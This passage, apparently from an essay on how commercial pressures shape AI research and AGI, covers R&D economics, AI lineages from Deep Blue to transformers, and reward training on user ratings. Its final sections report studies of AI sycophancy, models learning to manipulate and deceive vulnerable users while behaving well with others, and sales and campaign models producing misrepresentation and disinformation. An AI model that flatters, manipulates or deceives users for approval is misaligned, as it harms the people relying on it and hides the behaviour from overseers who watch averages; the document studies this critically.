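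*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) estimates the size of this effect for drug research during the Covid-19 pandemic. In its model, the best arrangement for society would have had 74 per cent more firms working on vaccines and 17 per cent more on novel compounds. Large rewards have also drawn many competitors into AI, but the percentages for drug research can't be carried over to it.

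Competition can also push companies into different lines of research. If the first example had only one product to discover, and two companies had an equal chance of getting it, each would expect 5. One of them would do better to switch to the foundational line for 8. Companies neglect that line only while there are plenty of products to discover, or a few very lucrative ones. If the single product were worth 50, six companies would pursue it before a seventh preferred the foundational line. Hopenhayn and Squintani analyse this crowding in *On the Direction of Innovation*. Researchers join a popular line without considering how much they reduce the chances of those already there. The popular lines need not be the most valuable, and may consist of small improvements in an area where improvements come easily, as they have for several years with language models.

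Patent fees might reduce racing. Llambias and Murphy (2026), in *Research Races*, argue that high fees encourage companies to pursue large, disruptive projects. Suppose the winner of the four-company race had to pay a fee of 5. Rushing would then bring 5, while staying with the careful method would bring (30 − 5)/4, or 6.25, so nobody would rush. But the same fee would not help the foundational line in the first example, because it would take 5 off both rewards and leave the gap at 2.

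Bryan and Lemus find that companies do take on difficult inventions when they expect to keep more of the value. A company that owned an AGI could keep much of its value by renting it out by the hour. It would keep less of the value of a better way of training neural networks, because any rival could copy the method after reading one paper. So the incentives are more likely to hold back research on easily shared methods than to discourage companies from pursuing AGI itself.

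Goertzel's example of a neglected method is predictive coding, an alternative to backpropagation. Backpropagation passes the error back through all the layers, so the whole network has to learn together. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer, and the connections adjust to reduce the mismatch. Parts of the network can then learn separately, and in principle the whole network could keep learning while in use, rather than only when its makers train a new version. In the interview with Digital Disruption, after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, Goertzel says that no big technology company had formed a research group to work on predictive coding, despite published evidence that it sometimes works better. He blames pressure to keep improving what already makes money.

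He also concedes that nobody had made predictive coding work at a huge scale, which is a respectable reason for a company not to pursue it. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley made some progress in *μPC* (2025), training predictive coding networks of up to 128 layers, but on simple classification tasks far from what a language model does. That work came from universities and a small company, VERSES, as Goertzel would expect. His claim about the large companies is hard to test from outside because they don't have to announce every research group, but none of them had announced a leading model trained this way by late 2026.

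Researchers originally adopted backpropagation for its efficiency, not because of commercial pressure. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, recount that in the 1980s it competed with an algorithm for networks called Boltzmann machines, which learned from local information much as the brain does. Backpropagation trained networks far more efficiently. Programmers later built the main deep learning libraries around it, so a rival algorithm now has to do without those tools or replace them.

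Goertzel has a team trying to scale up predictive coding, and he expects everyone to "jump on board" if it succeeds. If he is right, the industry isn't locked in to backpropagation in Arthur's sense, because companies would switch after one convincing demonstration. The difficulty would then be getting someone to pay for that demonstration.

### How varied AI research is

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tried to measure whether AI research was converging on fewer subjects. They took 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a site for sharing work before peer review, and picked out the AI papers by subject category and vocabulary. An algorithm then grouped words that tended to appear in the same abstracts into topics. The team removed the generic topics, which left more than 550.

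They used three kinds of diversity measure. The first, balance, is how evenly the papers are spread over the topics. One measure of concentration, the opposite of balance, is the sum of pᵢ² over all topics, where pᵢ is topic i's share of the papers. Four equal topics give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, while one topic with 70 per cent of the papers and three with 10 per cent each give 0.52. The Rao-Stirling measure also includes how different the topics are. It is the sum of pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ over pairs of topics, where the distance dᵢⱼ is larger for topics that seldom appear together. A field split between image recognition and theorem proving therefore scores higher than one split between two kinds of image recognition. The Weitzman measure adds up distances between topics without weighting them by the topics' shares, so a topic with few papers can count as much as a popular one.

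Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity both rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from 2017. Weitzman diversity levelled off at a different time. The pattern mostly held when the team used another topic algorithm, another way of finding AI papers, and equal samples from each year. The question mark in the title is fair, because the study found a plateau and only hints of a decline.

Klinger and colleagues compared companies with everyone else by repeatedly drawing samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015. Papers with at least one company author were less diverse than the rest on every measure. Companies concentrated more than academics on recommendation systems, advertising and using GPUs more efficiently, and less on medical scans, law and ethics.

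The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. The team compared 188 of them from 2018 to 2020, adjusting for how much each published. All twelve estimates for balance and Rao-Stirling diversity suggested that companies were narrower, but only three were more than two standard errors from zero. The narrowest organisations included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. Those universities work closely with companies, so commercial influence could be part of the reason. They also compete for prestige, which encourages work on popular subjects regardless of their commercial value.

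Companies had a disproportionate influence on AI research. They accounted for about 10 per cent of participation, but papers involving them received 26 citations on average, against 14 for the rest. The ratio was still about two to one after Klinger and colleagues adjusted for the papers' age, topics and number of institutions. About 60 per cent of company papers also had a university author. The team acknowledges that none of this shows that companies caused the plateau. They also leave open whether some of the variety was worth keeping, since researchers may stick to an old method only because they lack the skills or equipment for a better one.

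A bigger limitation is that the range of topics can grow while the range of methods shrinks, as would happen if researchers applied one kind of network to a hundred new subjects. That may be part of what happened after 2012. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe two waves of unification in those years. Around 2015, deep learning marginalized other methods in research on language and vision. Transformers then replaced the separate kinds of network that researchers had used in each field, and by 2022 they held the top places on most well-known tests.

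Many researchers welcomed this, partly because a method that works on every task might lead to AGI. Fishman and Hancox-Li think the analogy with unification in physics is weak. Physicists expect a single theory to cover many phenomena because all matter consists of the same particles, but there is no comparable reason to think that a transformer and a human mind share an underlying structure. Most AI also lacks the spiking of biological neurons, which respond only when their inputs change. Spiking networks, which researchers have proposed since the 1990s, use much less energy but are hard to run on standard hardware.

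Hardware doesn't explain everything. Biological neurons also transform each input before adding them together, and Fishman and Hancox-Li note that AI researchers could often copy this by changing a single line of code. Few have done so, because most care about performance and have little interest in resembling a brain. This is reasonable for someone with a product to improve, and it doesn't rule out AGI, since aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. But it does mean that the success of transformers so far shows only that they worked on the tests and machines people had.

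Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance, can entrench a design. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) describes a feedback loop in which benchmarks and the kinds of model that do well on them reinforce each other. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field's goals can also win by lottery, when incentives or luck lead people to adopt them without good reason. It criticises OpenAI for defining AGI by performance at "economically valuable work". Under that definition, research on what sells will almost automatically look like progress towards AGI.

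These are arguments rather than measurements, and Klinger and colleagues' data end more than two years before ChatGPT came out. According to Stanford University's more recent *AI Index Report 2025*, companies built nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024, up from 60 per cent in 2023, although universities still led in highly cited papers. Academics may therefore have as many ideas as ever but fewer chances to test them at full scale.

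### The price of computing

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit and said it would be free of any need to generate a financial return. Its backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received only about $130 million in donations. In March 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, explaining that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. The company capped investors' profits, with a limit of 100 times their investment for the earliest ones.

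Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI wrote at the time that selling a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but "would mean changing our focus", so it planned to license some of its technology instead. Less than a year later it was selling access to its models, and in November 2022 it released ChatGPT. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept about 26 per cent of the shares, compared with Microsoft's 27 per cent, and the right to appoint the board. The advertisements in ChatGPT came a few months later.

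The order of events suggests that OpenAI sought customers to pay for computing, rather than out of a desire for profit. It had already built its first two GPT models before it took Microsoft's investment or had a product to sell. Its researchers chose language models because the method improved with more computing, not because customers wanted it. If another method needed as much computing, its inventors would have to find customers too, even if the method had no commercial origins.

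Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company said that a safe superintelligence would be its only goal and only product, and that its business model would shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. By April 2025, it had raised about $3 billion with nothing to sell, so investors will sometimes fund research without a product. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that going straight to superintelligence was still the default plan, but that it might change because the work could take a long time and because he had come to see value in letting the public see powerful AI in use. He also said that bigger rivals spend much of their computing on serving customers, so their advantage in research is smaller than one would expect from their budgets.

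Those budgets are enormous, however. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. This is about a thousand times what Safe Superintelligence had raised. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. The same month, Fortune reported that Amazon alone planned about $220 billion in capital spending for 2026. Companies that have promised this much need income soon, and much of the equipment they are buying suits the models they already sell.

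### Whether companies search widely after all

The best evidence against this picture comes from the companies' recent progress. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, states that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also published the company's record of how well its models predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. That is less than five times the research group Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, similarly said that better training methods let a model reach a higher level with the same amount of computing or less, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*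 (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

Companies pay for new ideas and use them quickly, so they do more than buy chips and repeat themselves. Even Goertzel, who calls big technology companies unadventurous, says in the interview with Digital Disruption that DeepMind has people working on many different approaches to AGI, though he worries that its closer ties with Google will change that.

But a company can improve its algorithms for years while working only on language models and close variants of them. Kaplan's published measure, pretraining loss, is the average prediction penalty at the end of pretraining. It works well for comparing language models, but a knowledge graph, or a robot that learned by handling objects, would have no meaningful score on it. Kaplan's statement therefore rebuts the criticism that companies have stopped inventing, but not that they invent only within a narrow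 area.

Algorithmic progress also depends on access to computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little or even do harm in small training runs, and help only in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A university group that tested it on a small computing budget might reasonably give up. Predictive coding might help only in large runs, or it might not help at any scale, and small experiments may not be enough to tell which.

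Kaplan himself calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives the reason. Researchers need computing to find out which of their ideas work, and extra computing is useless without ideas to test. He uses a simple model, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of progress is proportional to

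(labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

Under this formula, a laboratory with equally good researchers but a hundredth of the computing power would progress about an eighth as fast (0.01^0.45). The exponents are rough guesses, and a small group with a much better idea could still beat a large one. But to prove the idea at full scale, the group would probably need money or machines from a company that already sells a language model.

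## What general systems took over from specialised ones

The first AGI may well come from a company that already sells language models, but having the same owner doesn't mean it descends from them. A later system descends from an earlier one only if it inherits something from it, which can be ideas, weights, data, hardware or organisations. Only some of these could pass an advertiser's aims on to a general intelligence.

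### Five channels of inheritance

Hardware, such as the chips built for video games, is the simplest thing that general systems took over from specialised ones. It makes them more capable and favours certain designs, but it doesn't give them an objective.

Ideas, such as a network design or a training method, spread mostly through published papers. A method can include an objective, but the next team to use the method can easily replace the objective.

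A new system inherits weights from an older one when developers continue training an existing network instead of starting from random numbers. Those weights can also carry a disposition, which nobody can simply identify by reading the weights and then delete. Experiments are needed to find out how much of it survives further training.

Training data can pass a tendency from one network to another even if they share no weights. Suppose people rate a chatbot's answers and tend to prefer flattery. A new network trained on their ratings will probably flatter too, even if it started from random weights. The same can happen if developers train it on the old chatbot's answers instead.

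The purpose of deployment passes from one model to the next through the organisation that trains them. A company that depends on advertising when it trains one model will probably still depend on it when it trains the next, and the same managers may choose the objectives for both. But a new owner or a new law could change that purpose without any change to the models' weights.

The worry about inherited objectives depends mainly on whether general systems take over weights, data and organisations from specialised ones. But in the best-known historical cases, they mostly took over ideas.

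### Deep Blue and expert systems

Later general systems took very little from Deep Blue. Its 480 chips could only play chess (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, *Deep Blue*, 2001). Each chip judged positions by more than 8,000 features, such as trapped pieces and the safety of the king. The designers could adjust how much a feature counted, but they couldn't add one without making a new chip. The chips in an earlier machine couldn't recognise when the players had bishops on opposite colours, which makes a draw much more likely. The team patched this in software, which slowed the machine down and caused odd results in its search.

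Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's three designers, recalls in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that machine learning for games was too primitive at the time to help them much. After the 1997 match, IBM turned down a rematch and moved on to other research. Its quiz-playing system Watson learned from sources such as Wikipedia and did not need chess features. In AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today*, Campbell attributes most of the progress since 1997 to machine learning.

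Other chess programs went on using designs like Deep Blue's. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) note in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that Stockfish, a champion program of 2016, had a very similar architecture. So a specialised design can do well for twenty years without leading to anything general.

The expert systems of the 1980s are a closer precedent for today's commercial AI, because companies built them to make money. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment in them at around $1 billion in 1985. An expert system stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, and a separate program called an inference engine applied them to each case. One system diagnosed illnesses, and another worked out how to configure minicomputers for Digital Equipment Corporation.

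Separating the engine from the rules looked like a route to generality, since a company could keep the engine and swap the rules. Several firms sold engines without rules, called shells. Customers didn't want them, because most of the cost of a system lay in collecting the knowledge and writing it down. The finished systems were also unreliable at the edges of what their rules covered, and they couldn't learn. Cheaper general-purpose computers soon overtook the special workstations that ran them.

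The parts of the technology that survived went into ordinary business software. Oracle and other database makers, for example, added rule processing as a feature. Senator also credits the boom with encouraging research on how machines could acquire knowledge automatically, partly by showing how expensive the manual way was. This commercial AI boom therefore ended without determining the objectives, or much else, of the systems that followed. It's only one boom, and a small one by present standards, but it counts against the idea that AGI must develop from whatever companies are selling now.

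### From AlphaGo to MuZero

The AlphaGo programs are better evidence that general systems descended from specialised ones. DeepMind began with a program for a single game and four years later had a method that could learn dozens of them, largely by removing things that earlier versions relied on.

The original AlphaGo had two neural networks. One learned to suggest moves, first from games between people and then by playing against itself. The other estimated who would win. AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible continuations, focusing mostly on moves the networks rated highly. It also relied on some hand-designed descriptions of the board and on "rollouts", fast simulated games that helped it judge a position. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

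Training on human games was the first specialised part to be dropped. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights. In each position, a search used the network's guesses to find better moves than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and predict the winner, which improved the next round of search. After three days, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Silver and Hassabis add in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) that the program also dropped the hand-designed features and the rollouts, and combined the two networks into one. It kept the tree search, self-play and the rules of Go.

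The team also tested whether starting from human games would have worked better. They trained an identical network to imitate experts, and it predicted experts' moves more accurately than the self-taught network, but the self-taught network beat it after less than a day of training. Another version, AlphaGo Master, used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but began with weights trained on human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days without such weights, won 89 of 100 games against it. The match doesn't isolate the effect of the inherited weights, because Master also kept the hand-designed features and the rollouts.

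Later in 2017, AlphaZero dropped most of what was specific to Go. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and mirror images, and AlphaGo Zero had used this to get eight training examples from each position. AlphaZero did without this method, which doesn't work in chess because pawns move in only one direction. Silver and colleagues used nearly the same settings for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaZero beat a three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, and lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to the most promising moves. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a game program could be both general and strong.

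MuZero no longer needed the rules of a game to plan its moves. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it used learned predictions instead. The network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. For any possible move, it then predicts how the list would change, how many points the move would earn and how promising the result would be. The tree search uses these predictions. The numbers don't have to describe the board in a way a person would recognise, as long as the predictions are accurate. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and learned 57 Atari video games, beating the previous best method in 42 of them.

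Later systems in this line reused the method of earlier ones but not their weights. Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, starting from random weights, so the chess player had learned nothing about Go. The objective was easy to change, and DeepMind deliberately changed it while keeping the rest of the method largely intact. AlphaGo Zero estimated the chance of winning, AlphaZero estimated the average result, including draws, and MuZero estimated whatever points a game awarded.

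This seems to be common for methods that began in games. Silver and colleagues point out that a widely used kind of reinforcement learning first appeared in a program for playing draughts, and that very similar algorithms later worked well in robotics, industrial control and online recommendations. The systems that use these algorithms did not take over the original program's goal of winning at draughts.

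### The transformer

The most important case for language models is the transformer, which a team at Google designed for machine translation. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed it as a replacement for recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and so can't make full use of graphics chips.

In a transformer, each word gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To work out how much one word should draw on another, the network multiplies the first word's query by the second word's key, number by number, and adds up the results. It then scales these scores, turns them into shares that add up to one, and takes the average of the values weighted by those shares:

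Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V,

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, d is the length of each key, and softmax is the function that produces the shares. If a word's scaled scores for two others are 2 and 0, softmax gives shares of about 0.88 and 0.12. The network can do this for every word at once by matrix multiplication.

The design scored 28.4 on BLEU in a standard English-to-German translation task. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score was more than 2 points above the best earlier result, and training took three and a half days on eight graphics chips.

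The formula works on any sequence, not just text to be translated. Vaswani and colleagues had already applied the design to parsing English sentences and planned to try it on images, audio and video. OpenAI's GPT models kept only the half of the design that produces the output, and OpenAI trained them from random weights on web pages instead of pairs of translated sentences. Google had a commercial interest in translation, but OpenAI took over only the design.

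### How predicting text produced broad ability

The training objective of an LLM is narrow, but it involves predicting many kinds of text. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the GPT-2 paper, gives examples of translation found in ordinary web pages. In one, somebody complains about the word "perfume" and says that it is somewhat better in French, and the next word is "parfum". A network that has learned no French might give that word a probability of one in a thousand, for a penalty of 6.9. One that has learned the word might give it a probability of one half, for a penalty of 0.7. Training therefore strengthens whatever in the network helps with French, even though translation is not an explicit objective.

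The same happens with summaries, arithmetic, computer code and arguments, because the internet has examples of all of them. In Radford and colleagues' formal account, a system for one task estimates the probability of an output given an input, while a general system estimates it given both the input and the task. Written language can specify the task as well as the input, so a single text predictor can in principle handle any task that people write about. The penalty on the answers to a particular task is part of the penalty on the whole text, so a model with the lowest possible penalty overall would also have the lowest possible penalty on each task. No real model reaches that minimum, so how much ability training produces has to be measured.

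GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion weights and could do some tasks without being trained for them specifically. On a reading comprehension test, it matched or beat three of four older systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. A year later, GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues tested it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) by describing a task in the prompt, sometimes with a few examples, while keeping its weights fixed. It answered 64.3 per cent of a set of trivia questions correctly without examples and 71.2 per cent with them. It still did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Brown and colleagues also left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training. If it only recognises tasks, this would support Goertzel's complaint that language models cover an enormous range without going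 far beyond it.

Even for GPT-2, OpenAI relied on a commercial service to select the training data. It collected about 8 million documents linked from Reddit, a discussion site that sells advertising, using only posts with a score of at least 3 from users' votes. Users had voted for what they found interesting or funny, and those votes determined which documents went into the training data.

### The bitter lesson

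In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) offers a general explanation for why so little of the older systems survived. Computing gets exponentially cheaper, so methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, eventually beat methods that depend on human knowledge of a subject. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the knowledge can make it harder to use more computing. In the 1970s, for example, speech recognition programs based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did far more calculation.

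If Sutton is right, a general system won't need the tax law or medical guidelines that a company spends years writing into a program. It will learn those subjects itself and take over only the parts of the program that would work on any subject. Most specialised products, and the aims behind them, would then have little influence on AGI.

Sutton is only partly right to count Deep Blue as a victory for search over chess knowledge. IBM did more than double the number of chess chips after losing to Garry Kasparov in 1996. But Campbell and colleagues decided that the search was already good enough, and spent most of their time before the rematch improving how the machine evaluated positions, with a grandmaster's help. Human knowledge may have decided a close match, even though chess programs would not keep relying on it.

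Language models also only partly fit the bitter lesson. They use a general method and a huge amount of computing, but they learn from human writing, whereas Sutton wanted machines that make their own discoveries. AlphaGo Zero could do without human games because the rules of Go determine who has won. No such rules determine whether legal advice is sound or an essay is good, so developers still depend on human examples and judgements for much of this work. The bitter lesson is a good reason to expect hand-written knowledge to disappear, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of data that companies collect from their customers.

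### From general models to specialised products

The idea that general systems descend from specialised ones assumes that specialised systems come first, and for a long time they did. Willison (2026) quotes the novelist Robin Sloan, who observes that landmark systems from the Mark I Perceptron to AlphaFold each had a particular purpose. Sloan adds that language models were also trained for a purpose but turned out to do far more.

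According to Brown and colleagues, language researchers first trained lists of numbers to represent words and fed them into a different network for each task. By 2018 they were fine-tuning the same pretrained transformer for each task, which removed the need for separate designs but still required thousands of examples. GPT-3 could do some tasks from a written instruction alone.

Products then began to use general models. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, released in 2021, ran on a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. Senator counted papers with large language models in their titles at AAAI, a major AI conference, and found 2 in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. At AAAI's sister conference for applications, large language models first appeared in the papers on systems in use in 2025, in four of the nine. Titles are a rough guide, and some specialised systems still have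 their own designs, but a company that wants an assistant for lawyers today will usually start with a general model and adapt it.

A legal assistant made in this way comes from a general model, which is unaffected if later training makes the assistant confused or biased. The assistant can influence AGI only if developers use something from it to build general models.

### What products send back

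User data is the most direct route from specialised products to general systems. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking people on its consumer plans, including those who used its coding tool, whether it could train future models on their conversations. If they agreed, it said, it would keep their data for up to five years. In March 2026, GitHub announced that it would train AI models on how individual customers used Copilot unless they opted out. This data shows what customers ask for and, in a coding tool, which suggestions they accept.

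User ratings can transfer an objective to a general system more directly. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as part of the reward for an update to its GPT-4o model. It had withdrawn the update within days because the model had become too flattering.

Developers also get ideas for training tasks from products. In its December 2025 report on the model DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek described turning one pretrained model into several specialists, in areas such as mathematics, programming and searching the web, and then training the final general model on their output. The final model therefore learned from specialised ones through data, although the specialists themselves came from a general model. Several of the specialities, such as writing software, were also things that customers pay for.

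Evaluations affect what developers try to improve, even though they pass on no weights or data. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced GDPval, a test of work tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy. OpenAI later cited GDPval results when releasing new models. If a developer picks the training method that scores best on such a test, the market has influenced the model even if no customer's data went into it.

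It is hard to tell how much this matters. Companies rarely publish what share of their training data comes from products, and pretraining still uses far more text than customers' ratings could supply. But a small amount of data late in training can change behaviour a lot, as it did in the flattering update. The original premise that general systems grow out of specialised ones fits the record poorly, except that general systems did take over ideas from them. A narrower version fits well, in which general models lead to products that help shape the next general models.

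| Earlier system and its successors | Ideas | Weights | Data | Hardware | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue to later general systems | Evidence that large-scale search works | None | None | None; the chips only played chess | IBM went on to build Watson |
| Expert systems to later general systems | Few; rule processing went into databases | None | Very little | None; cheaper computers replaced the workstations | Few of the specialist firms lasted |
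| AlphaGo to MuZero | Tree search and learning from self-play | None | None after DeepMind dropped human games | Google's AI chips | DeepMind throughout |
| Translation transformer to LLMs | The network design | None | None; web pages replaced translated sentences | Graphics chips already in use | Google published the design and rivals adopted it |
| LLM products to later LLMs | Training tasks and evaluations | Often, when developers continue training a model | Conversations, ratings and model outputs | Data centres built to serve customers | Usually the same companies |

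## Which behaviours commercial training rewards

Companies train later general models on conversations and ratings from their products, so customers' tastes can affect systems that nobody built for a particular market. This becomes a problem when people pay for, or give high ratings to, behaviour that a careful designer would try to prevent.

### How a rating changes a model

Users' preferences can influence a model at several points in its development. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI fine-tunes a pretrained model on good answers from people or existing models, then runs reinforcement learning that combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. Before a release, a small number of users try the new version, and OpenAI looks at their ratings, their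 choices between pairs of answers and how they use it. So users would influence which version the company released even if their ratings played no part in the reward.

The standard objective for this kind of reinforcement learning is to make the following quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π₀).

Here x is the user's message, y is an answer and r is the reward. The model in training, π, gives each possible answer a probability, and E is the average over messages and the model's answers. The second term is a penalty for moving away from π₀, the model as it was before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over π's answers, which is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence. Without the penalty, models tend to start producing odd text that happens to score well.

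The best possible solution has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Each answer's old probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β), and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. The model is initially equally likely to point out the flaw or praise the plan. The reward is the share of users who would click thumbs-up, which is 0.6 for the candid answer and 0.8 for the flattering one. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. The chance of flattery rises from 50 per cent to 7.4/8.4, or about 88 per cent.

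It stops at 88 per cent because of the penalty. At that point, the average reward has risen by 0.076 and the penalty is 0.033, for a net gain of 0.043. At 100 per cent, the reward would have risen by 0.1, but the penalty would be 0.069, reducing the net gain to 0.031.

Most users in this example were happy with the candid answer, yet the model almost stops giving it. The result also depends heavily on β. Flattery rises to 60 per cent if β is 0.5 and to 98 per cent if β is 0.05, so two companies with the same customers and ratings could end up with very different chatbots.

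The formula also implies that if two answers earn the same reward, training doesn't change the ratio between their probabilities. If users like two pieces of financial advice equally, but one will ruin them in a year, training on their ratings won't make the ruinous advice rarer relative to the other. Real training only approximates this solution, and because the same weights produce every answer, rewarding one behaviour can also change others.

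### The flattering update

User ratings were one of several changes in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Others affected how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

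A made-up example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives flattery 0.1 less reward than candour. If β is 0.1 and the model was equally likely to flatter or be candid before training, it flatters 27 per cent of the time afterwards. If the company keeps the main signal unchanged but adds a user rating that favours flattery by 0.2, flattery gets 0.1 more reward overall, and the model flatters 73 per cent of the time.

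According to OpenAI, the updated model complimented users, but it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. It did well on the standard tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it, though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, but none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, so user approval influenced both the training reward and the decision to release.

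OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on a Friday. By Sunday it had changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This is the clearest public case of customer ratings making a leading model worse, but the account is OpenAI's own. The company says only that the ratings "likely" amplified the problem, and it didn't publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without them.

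### Why flattery gets good ratings

People often prefer flattery even when it does them no good. In October 2025, a team led by Myra Cheng at Stanford University reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. The team ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Participants who got a sycophantic chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

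A company that ignored ratings and tracked only whether people came back might therefore still make its chatbot more sycophantic. Neither ratings nor return visits reflect the effect on the other person in the quarrel.

In an earlier simulation, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models directly on approval from simulated users, in settings that resembled ordinary chatbot use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings, which is worse than flattery. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else.

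This can happen because the training objective has a separate solution for each message. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of giving a manipulative answer. Vulnerable users can be identified from what they write, and they give manipulation 0.5 more reward than an honest answer. Other users give it 0.5 less. With β at 0.1, the chance of manipulation rises to about 60 per cent for vulnerable users and falls almost to zero for the rest. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, the overall rate rises from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent. A company that looked only at the average would see almost no change.

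Williams and Carroll's experiment used simulated users, and real users may be harder to tell apart. But the GPT-4o update passed tests that relied on overall approval, so the warning against relying on averages was justified.

### Training models to win customers

Thumbs-up ratings are only a rough measure of commercial success. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used a closer one to train two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, each with about 8 billion weights. For the sales task, a model read an Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote two pitches. GPT-4o mini played twenty simulated customers with different personalities, who each chose between the pitches. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the pitch the majority preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' reasons.

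They did the same with campaign statements for real political candidates and with social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content, and human evaluators checked its accuracy. The results for text feedback were as follows, as percentages of messages:

| Task | Harmful behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
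|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections | Disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
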